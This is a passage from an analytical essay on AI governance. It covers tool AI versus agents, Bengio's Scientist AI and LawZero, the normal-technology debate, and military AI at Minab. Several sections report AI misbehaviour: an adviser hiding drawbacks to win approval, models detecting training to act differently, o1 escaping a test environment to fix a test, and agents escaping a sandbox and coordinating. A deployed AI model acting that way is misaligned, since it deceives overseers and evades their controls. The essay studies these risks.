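The history shows that medicine depends on other industries, but it doesn't show that those industries need general AI. People built the helium plants and the penicillin factories without any AI. Engineers with good specialised tools in chemistry, chip design and logistics could presumably build the next ones faster, and Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how much faster general agents would be. Their goals, lifespans beyond 120 years and machines that repair cells, are also much more ambitious than producing enough vaccine for a pandemic. Mechanize has a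 commercial interest in the conclusion as well, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

AI companies make a related claim about research. *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that agents may contribute more through unglamorous scientific work than through breakthroughs like AlphaFold. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says agents may transform research as they have transformed coding, but its biggest question for policymakers is how anyone will check all the ideas they produce. In medicine, much of that checking is done through clinical trials, which Bostrom gives as one reason even near-AGI systems would be slow to reduce death rates.

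Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, their argument supports general agents that can do human jobs, which need not be superintelligent. The Statement on Superintelligence would not prohibit such agents, though Aguirre would allow them only with limited autonomy or ability. Barnett and colleagues' plan to use AI throughout the economy, on trillions of chips, conflicts much more directly with MIRI's proposal to stop advanced AI development.

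### How much risk a delay adds

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates can be used to work out the risk of waiting to build general AI. His 2020 book *The Precipice* gives the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. He puts asteroids and comets at about 1 in 1,000,000 and all natural hazards together at about 1 in 10,000, with most of that risk coming from supervolcanoes. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports his estimates as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for all causes combined. His figure for AI that does not share human values is 1 in 10.

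Suppose that superintelligence would completely remove one of these hazards, and that a ban delays it by 50 years. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the delay exposes humanity to half the risk Ord estimates. Now suppose that the extra research lowers the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by just 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Risk added by a 50-year delay | Compared with a 0.1-point cut in AI risk |
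| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 10 million | 2,000 times smaller |
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 20 times smaller |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 60, or 1.7 points | 17 times larger |

Asteroids and other natural hazards are therefore a very weak reason to hurry. Bostrom (2009) reasons that these risks are low because humans have already survived eruptions and impacts for tens of thousands of years. Engineered pandemics are a stronger reason, since they make a 50-year delay worthwhile only if it reduces AI risk by more than 1.7 percentage points. That may still be achievable, as it would mean lowering Ord's 10% to about 8.3%. But Ord's hazards other than AI add up to about 9% a century, and to outweigh all of them, the delay would have to cut AI risk nearly in half.

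Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, suspects that even this understates the uncertainty, and finds it unclear which kinds of AI catastrophe the 10% covers. The result for asteroids would hold even if Ord's estimate were off by a factor of a thousand. For engineered pandemics, an error of up to threefold in either direction means the delay could add between 0.6 and 5 points of risk.

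The wait need not be 50 years. Suppose that AI risk starts at Ord's 10% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if it waits until another year would add more background risk than the AI risk it would remove. The best wait would be about 130 years if asteroids were the only other danger, 88 for all natural hazards, 33 for engineered pandemics, and 23 for all of Ord's hazards other than AI. If the aim is instead to give people alive today the longest lives, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately, or after about five years with the lower death rate of 0.75%. Ordinary deaths from disease and old age are therefore a much stronger argument for haste than the risk from asteroids, but only for someone who gives little or no weight to future generations.

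### Whether superintelligence would remove the danger

These calculations all assume that a successful superintelligence would eliminate the other hazards immediately. If it removed only half of the risk from engineered pandemics, a 50-year delay would add 0.8 points instead of 1.7. The assumption is fairly safe for asteroids, which don't adapt to defences. It is less safe for attacks by terrorists and hostile governments, because they change their plans in response to better defences and may have powerful AI of their own.

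AI may also add to these dangers before it reaches superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and that destabilising AI developments could make war between great powers more likely. If the race to superintelligence raises the risk of a pandemic or a war by more than superintelligence would later reduce it, a delay makes people safer from those hazards as well as from AI.

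Bostrom shares part of this worry. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will more likely rise than fall, and he mentions specialised systems that help people make bioweapons. But he sees this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, because a more advanced AI might help defend against them. A pause that begins before the dangerous systems appear would avoid this problem, but it is partly too late for that because models like Anthropic's Mythos already exist. Under a ban, people would have to manage the danger without a superintelligence to help.

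Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports Ord's estimate that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes, and says he wants most of the effort to go into human-made risks. Narrow tools could therefore make it less risky to wait for superintelligence, even if they can't do everything a superintelligence could. If better detection and faster vaccines halved the risk from engineered pandemics, they would also halve the amount that a 50-year delay adds to that risk.

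## The case for restricting autonomy instead of breadth

Someone who thinks that general AI is needed to prevent disasters can still object to AI that pursues goals. They may consider a system that knows about physics, medicine, finance and politics safe as long as it only answers questions and people decide what to do with the answers. A ban based on this view would restrict autonomy but not breadth. Aguirre counts autonomy as one of three ingredients of danger, but Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio emphasize it most, and each has described how a safe system might work. The request "find the best way to deflect this asteroid" is a good test of their designs because it asks for a plan, and a good enough plan leaves people little to do except carry it out.

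### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute to donors. The institute, now called MIRI, then hoped to build a superintelligent agent with goals that suit humanity. Karnofsky thought such an agent had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI.

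Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no incentive to deceive anyone. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating the action *A* that would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then displays *A*, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out *A*. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed this was possible for nearly all existing software and expected, with less confidence, that it would be for general AI too.

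For the asteroid, engineers would choose *P*, perhaps the distance by which the asteroid misses the Earth, and supply *D*, the orbital measurements and a list of available rockets. The tool would return a ranked list of missions. If another month of observations would improve the ranking, the tool would suggest them and astronomers would decide whether to make them, whereas an agent might book the telescope itself. People would also decide what "best" means, what other data to collect, which mission to fly and whether to fly it.

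Yudkowsky, who already worked at the institute, replied within months. He accepted that tool AI might be the right approach, but thought it sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in ordinary English. Google Maps has a complete map and uses well-understood search methods, he argued, but a general planner would need a model of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search among far more plans than any computer could check one by one, and a way to explain the result. Programmers could get any of these wrong. Computer scientists spent decades finding a program that solves every position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, so a tool that beat human plans in general would have to do original research and write its own code.

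Explaining the program's answers may be the hardest part. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. Programmers could instead select for reports that people understand and believe, but then they would be selecting words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which fulfills the request because it ends the disease and takes no money.

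None of this makes the asteroid tool look very dangerous, as long as *P* is a distance that engineers can calculate themselves. Yudkowsky's worry applies more to requests to maximise somebody's satisfaction or understanding. He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, and factory robots and trading programs also act directly, because consulting a person isn't worth the effort.

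### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could have everything they want from a superintelligence without building a single all-purpose agent. Under his alternative, "comprehensive AI services", developers would build many systems, each with a bounded task, including developing new services. Together the systems could eventually do any job at a superhuman level, though none would have a goal beyond its own job.

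Drexler allows individual services to have broad knowledge. A translation system might translate better if it knew chemistry, history and psychology, and a superintelligent one could use all of that knowledge to translate a text and then stop. He expects strong optimisation to keep it on task, because training for quality and efficiency penalises computation spent on anything else. This is plausible for translation, where each job is short and has a clear end, but less obvious for running a company, where acquiring money and influence is part of doing the work well.

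Drexler's outline of an engineering design service fits the asteroid request closely. One component would talk to officials about what they want, and another would turn the conversation into technical specifications. The core of the service would repeatedly generate, simulate and score candidate missions. Other systems would look for risks and compare rival designs before anybody built a spacecraft. Officials would decide how much to spend and what chance of failure to accept, then choose from options with different costs, benefits and risks. The software could discard only the options that some alternative beats or equals in every respect, without combining costs, benefits and risks into one score. He regards this human involvement as part of the service, because designers cannot satisfy wishes they have not asked about.

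He expects people to hand over some decisions for the sake of speed, as they do in missile guidance. Similarly, software would steer the spacecraft in its last minutes, when a command from Earth might arrive too late. But strategic decisions are slower. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options, and senior officials will have the time and the motive to keep the choice for themselves.

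Drexler also has an answer to the fear that a superhuman adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose that the adviser's developers train it to get asteroids deflected. It can recommend either of two missions, and without a mission the asteroid will hit. The figures here are invented:

| Advice | Chance that the mission works | Chance that officials approve it | Chance of deflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
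| Mission A, described accurately | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Mission B, described accurately | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Mission A, with its drawbacks hidden | 90% | 80% | 72% |

An adviser trained on the last column scores best by hiding the drawbacks. Drexler would train it on the first column of figures, which gives the result assuming officials have already accepted the advice. Mission A then scores 90% however the adviser describes it, so the adviser has no incentive to manipulate officials into approving a mission. A mission could still meet its specifications in a way that nobody would want. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may become more popular than the most accurate, as already happens with news.

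A society with such services could also use them to build dangerous agents. Drexler listed this among the risks, but thought there would be remarkably little incentive to build open-ended, self-transforming agents when services could already do everything useful. He did not dismiss concerns about agents, and the blog post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later remark that their importance is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that people who had learned to make well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to make badly behaved agents.

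### Bengio's Scientist AI

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and colleagues, sets out the most technical version of the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They say an agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances" (the actions open to it), and they think a system must have all three to escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and take no action except to report probabilities.

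The first component is a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data. It gives a theory more weight if the theory fits the data well and if it is short. Every extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The second component, which the authors call an inference machine, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and returns the probability that *Y* is true. In simplified form, the calculation is

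P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories *T*. The machine works out how likely the answer would be under each theory, multiplies by the weight of that theory, and adds up the results. No computer could go through every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the total, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

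Suppose the observations make it 60% likely that the asteroid is solid rock and 40% likely that it is a loose pile of rubble. A certain push has a 95% chance of working on rock but only a 50% chance on rubble. The machine should then report 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. A system that assumed the more likely theory was true would report 95%, and officials might wrongly decide they didn't need a second spacecraft. The same calculation can show which measurement would be most informative. Here it would probably be one that distinguishes rock from rubble, and people would decide whether to send a probe to make it.

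In the third part of the design, Scientist AI would be trained differently from most agents, which developers often train by reinforcement learning, rewarding actions for their results. Rewarding even a question-answering system for long-run accuracy could make it dangerous, because it could improve its predictions by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, receive no reward for anything that happens after it answers, and keep no memory between questions. It would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true, which should help it learn about human lies and ambitions without imitating them.

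A forecast can still change what it describes. A warning that an asteroid will hit may prompt a mission that makes the warning false, and if the system takes that mission into account, it may predict a miss and reassure everyone. Bengio and his co-authors suggest asking what would happen if the system's answer had no effect on the world. Astronomers would ask whether the asteroid would hit if nobody acted on the forecast, which is what they already want to know.

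Bengio and colleagues concede that two common uses could bring the danger back. Asking for a plan of action introduces some agency, and a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and feeding back the results. Engineers who want to deflect an asteroid would therefore be safer proposing missions themselves than asking the system for the best one. They could ask how likely each mission is to succeed and to cause various kinds of harm. They would still decide which missions to consider, how much risk to accept and whether to launch, but they would get less help inventing new missions.

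Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 (LawZero, 2025), and it has since worked on this problem. Its overview of the design describes adding a generator that proposes ideas and a separate, neutral estimator that judges them, so that the generator doesn't assess its own suggestions. In another study, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models and found that the models could often identify which sentence they had been reading when the disturbance occurred. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might use them to detect that it is being trained and behave better than it otherwise would.

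LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Ordinary, auditable code would handle any searching or tool use, and a guardrail would withhold an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it were too far above those from staying silent. To cause a catastrophe with the guardrail in place, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and training would not favour them.

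The proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it also doesn't cover the safety of larger agents that use the predictor as a component. A predictor with no hidden goals could still cause an asteroid mission to fail if it is wrong about the rubble. Almost everything else in the design depends on the step that separates claims from facts, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for that step but no finished algorithm. As of 2025, researchers had tried the method for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields, so nobody knows yet whether a Scientist AI could match a leading general model.

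### When advice matters as much as action

All three designs rely on people to judge the answers, which Yudkowsky doubted they could always do. If a program offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm this by reasoning, and a harmful protein might seem just as promising. A summary can also omit the one drawback people would have cared about. And the more often a system is right, the less carefully its users check it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* returns to Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, to show the effects of such reliance. Google Maps and the similar app Waze only give directions, but when thousands of drivers follow them, traffic changes, sometimes for the worse, even though every driver was free to take another road.

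Advice can also lead people to hand over control. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of every available resource, and one of the most useful is the AI itself. A mission in which the AI runs the spacecraft, orders the parts and revises the plan every hour may have a better chance of success than one that waits for committee decisions. If so, an honest tool would rank that plan first. Officials could reject it, but they would have to accept a higher risk of impact.

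*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that language models used as tools will leave behind detailed plans that later agents can carry out. If so, a ban on agents would not be enough by itself, because any agent that got around the ban would start with a great advantage. The post considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while there are fewer plans to use. That would be reckless for anyone who expects the first powerful agents to be uncontrollable.

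The designers' main reply is to have other systems check the advice. Drexler would have competing systems criticise each plan, and thinks it would be easy to stop them from colluding. Bengio and his co-authors would have a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from releasing the first one's answer, and they want any guard system to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Checks should work well for much of the asteroid plan, since separate teams can recalculate a trajectory with ordinary software, but they would work less well for predictions of how rival governments will react to the launch.

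Having people check a system's plans does little when the user wants to cause harm. A system can explain how to make a biological weapon without acting or having goals, and the person who asked won't be looking for reasons to reject the plan. Restricting autonomy would therefore do almost nothing to reduce this danger, and greater breadth increases it. Karnofsky said only that tools are much safer than agents, and Bengio and his co-authors say that technical measures against misuse will need the support of laws and treaties.

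### Branwen's objection

Branwen mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools even if the tools are safer. The argument is partly economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double its speed, and removing the person becomes more tempting as the software improves. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Customers also usually want a result, such as arriving somewhere, more than advice on how to get it.

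The other part is that agents learn better. A program that chooses which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources than one that doesn't make these choices. Similarly, a medical trial that reviews its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer, so with enough experience to learn when acting is useless, it should never do worse than a tool. Yudkowsky made a similar argument before 2012, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky quotes the passage and finds it vague.

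The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is or how much freedom an agent needs to get it. Choosing training examples is a much more limited kind of action than pursuing a goal in the outside world. Much of what Branwen counts as agency happens inside the computer, including the way a network gives more weight to some parts of its input. A law could allow all of that and still forbid a system from spending money or sending commands without approval. For experiments in the outside world, Karnofsky would have the tool recommend what data to collect, and Bengio's design calculates which experiment would be most informative and leaves people to run it. Both approaches give up some speed but keep much of the benefit of choosing well.

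The lost speed matters more for some tasks than for others. Human review is too slow for high-frequency trading. Some disasters also move quickly, and a government under cyberattack may not have an hour to consider its options. But an asteroid mission might take five years to build and fly, and a month of human review would lengthen it by less than 2%. The economic argument for autonomy is therefore weakest for the slow, rare hazards that supporters of safe AI often mention.

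Competition can also be a reason to restrict agents, because no rule would be needed if tools were always just as profitable. Karnofsky had heard the argument that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to wait for a theory of safe goals either, and he suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### What has happened since

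The language models of the early 2020s could discuss almost anything, yet they did nothing until somebody typed a question. Many people had expected such general ability to require an agent, so the models at first seemed to support Karnofsky's argument. The separation he relied on lets programmers leave the execution step out of an agent, but it also lets them add one to a chatbot, and developers soon did.

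By 2026 agents were being used even for scientific research, where Bengio hoped to make them unnecessary. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of ARIA, a British government agency that funds such research, describe AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. The AI Scientist, which is an agent, unlike Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, goes from an idea to a finished paper on its own. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, and *Nature* published the research behind the system in March 2026. These projects show that agents can do science, but not that a non-agent working with human experimenters would do it worse, because nobody has yet run a full-scale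 Scientist AI for comparison.

Branwen's economic prediction has held up very well. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with it in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, writing that companies make their systems more agentic because it "makes business sense". They also argue that engineers cannot keep an AI docile just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Their example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The evidence for Branwen's claim about learning is more mixed. Leading models still get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed data, as a tool would, though reinforcement learning has since made them considerably better at mathematics and programming.

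Drexler's forecast is harder to score. One general model now does translation, programming and engineering, so the specialised services he expected have become less separate than he thought. But many of today's agents take a bounded task from a person, finish it and stop, and he always counted such agents as services. The incentive to build broad agents was clearly much stronger than he supposed.

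Bengio never predicted that companies would stop at tools. The 2025 proposal already included a version of Scientist AI that checks the actions of other companies' agents and blocks the dangerous ones. LawZero now promotes Scientist AI for that purpose, and its current research includes agents built on the predictor.

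## The case that warnings should cover the AI systems already in use

Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was narrow and had no goals, and doctors decided how to respond to its alerts, so no limit on breadth or autonomy would have affected it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made it look accurate in testing, but a doctor who has already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis doesn't need the prediction.

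In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect most of the harm from AI to come from people and organisations that use it carelessly or selfishly. They regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk of extinction much more seriously in *ASI existential risk* (2025), but he thinks the danger lies in the power that advanced science gives to whoever has it, and that warnings about rogue machines miss this.

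### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they reduce their thesis to the claim that a more capable model affects society only after developers turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so people have many opportunities to intervene.

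The two authors doubt, for the same reason, that an AI system will suddenly take over. A system has to perform well on minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory. A system that behaves well until it has enough power would be harder to catch, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider this an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and because financial controls and safety rules already limit what any one actor can do.

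They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no observation is likely to settle whether it will happen.

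Astronomers responded to the 2% chance of impact by observing YR4 more closely, so the asteroid is an odd example to use in arguing that speculative risks deserve less attention. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks. But astronomers can measure an orbit without bringing the asteroid any nearer, whereas the most informative test of a superintelligence may be to build one. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly, rejects this use of the "speculative" category in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It also disputes that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems that have the wrong goals.

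Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 guide that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. Since then, in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, searched the internet for solutions to the test and coordinated with one another. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, discussed the incident with Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, and still puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien invasion. He may be right that cheating on a test is a long way from killing everyone, but a closed test environment is one of the simplest controls, and the agents escaped it.

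Narayanan has also qualified the thesis. The guide says that it holds even if AI starts to improve itself, because most of the limits on AI's power lie outside the software. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends it "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. In November, Meta's AI chief warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the result, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An executive's forecast isn't proof, but a leading developer now expects the exception that Narayanan allows.

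### Whether the warnings compete

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence do harm whether or not they are true, because they draw attention away from other problems. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). Governments could in theory deal with both the risks of superintelligence and the problems of current AI, he wrote, but their time, money and political capital are limited. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. Similarly, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to Congress, he said it was not meant to address what current models could do, and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

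O'Shaughnessy also argued that fear of superintelligence might lead governments to accept expensive policies, such as licences that small companies and open-source developers could not easily obtain. He objected that this fear moves decisions into security forums like the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say. These political arguments don't depend on his technical doubts, which have held up poorly. He thought the rising expense of training would be hard to sustain and noted that self-driving cars had yet to deliver the expected benefits.

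Others put more of the blame on the companies. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can protect everyone else. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, written after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in 2026, criticizes interviewers for treating industry insiders with awe and ignoring outside critics. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies influence the rules by deciding which risks people talk about.

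These critics have good evidence that companies prefer to discuss future models. That evidence is weaker against campaigners like MIRI and PauseAI, who want to stop the companies' most important project. A ban on superintelligence would presumably hurt OpenAI more than a privacy law would. Nielsen adds that many prominent people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by working on superintelligence.

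### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is always dual use, meaning the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger, because the useful truths and the dangerous ones are so closely related.

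The next step in the argument is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and nobody knows of one yet. A superintelligence that greatly accelerated science could find one in a few years when it might otherwise have taken centuries, and could help unskilled people use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence that such groups have mostly lacked.

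Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this to hold, because armies, open-source groups and rival companies will each decide for themselves what a model may reveal. The biologist Kevin Esvelt also found that a few hundred dollars was enough to undo the safeguards of one openly available model. Nielsen contrasts the simple goal of understanding reality, which experiments can check, with the complicated rules a safe model needs, which people will keep disagreeing about.

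If Nielsen is right, a superintelligence that obeys its owners perfectly does not make the world safe. He suspects that work on alignment, which tries to make AI do what people intend, has increased the danger. Training from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, which helped start the current race. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would prefer work that strengthens institutions and defences outside the companies.

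Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society usually deals with new dangers as they appear. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and defenders will have AI too. He expects this to work well at first, but doubts that it will keep working if abilities jump suddenly. Nor is defence guaranteed to be as easy as attack. Much therefore depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists, and nobody can currently estimate with confidence how likely that is.

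Nielsen says he is writing about superintelligence, not today's models. But he worries because of the power a system confers, and a system doesn't need to be broad or have goals to confer power. A specialised system could confer a great deal of it in a single field.

### Biological models

This seems most likely in biology. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that software they had built to find new medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, though they did not make any of them. The software was narrow and only gave suggestions, so neither a ban on superintelligence nor a limit on autonomy would have applied. Models that learn from genetic sequences raise similar concerns. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, one of the largest of these models, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training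 data.

Yudkowsky's possible exception for AI that learns only biology makes sense if the danger is a machine that outwits people, because the model would have no information about people. But if the danger is the knowledge itself, a superhuman biology model is one of the last systems anyone should exempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor would address the risk after the design stage, because an attacker with a design still needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. In their May 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these defences. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

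Their original essay went too far in arguing that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online. Nielsen answers that combining scattered findings from the literature is much of what an outstanding scientist does, and that models are getting better at it. The update to the essay concedes that AI may lower some of the barriers to information. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes a position between the two camps. She accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks that strict limits on who can have powerful models would be ineffective and damage freedom. She too prefers to build up society's defences.

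### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted 123 children killed, a figure that Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* repeats. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

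American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans for strikes. It used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications. Maven is therefore a specialised product with a general model inside it, which makes it hard to classify as either narrow or general AI.

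Investigators have traced much of what went wrong to an outdated targeting database. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

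The software's part is much less clear. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that any AI system independently chose to attack a school. The head of US Central Command says that people made the final decision about every target, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person did so in this case. Former military officials have blamed humans for the outdated data. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, almost eight months after the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence.

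The software could have contributed without malfunctioning. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. Palantir has since built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, so better specialised software may be part of the remedy.

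A person's approval gives little protection if the person has neither the time nor the information to refuse. The strike formally met the main demand of people who would restrict autonomy, because the software advised and humans decided. But American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance and could review several at once, but officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for checking, and the military had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

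Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, a large omission from an account of AI's current harms. They also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks. The use of a commercial language model to rank bombing targets looks like a clear counterexample. The strike fits their broader view better, since the harm came from a hurried organisation with bad records rather than a machine with its own aims. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) similarly describes AI risks as systemic, arising from how capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact. It also warns that some future AI may be uncontrollable, so one document can cover both concerns.

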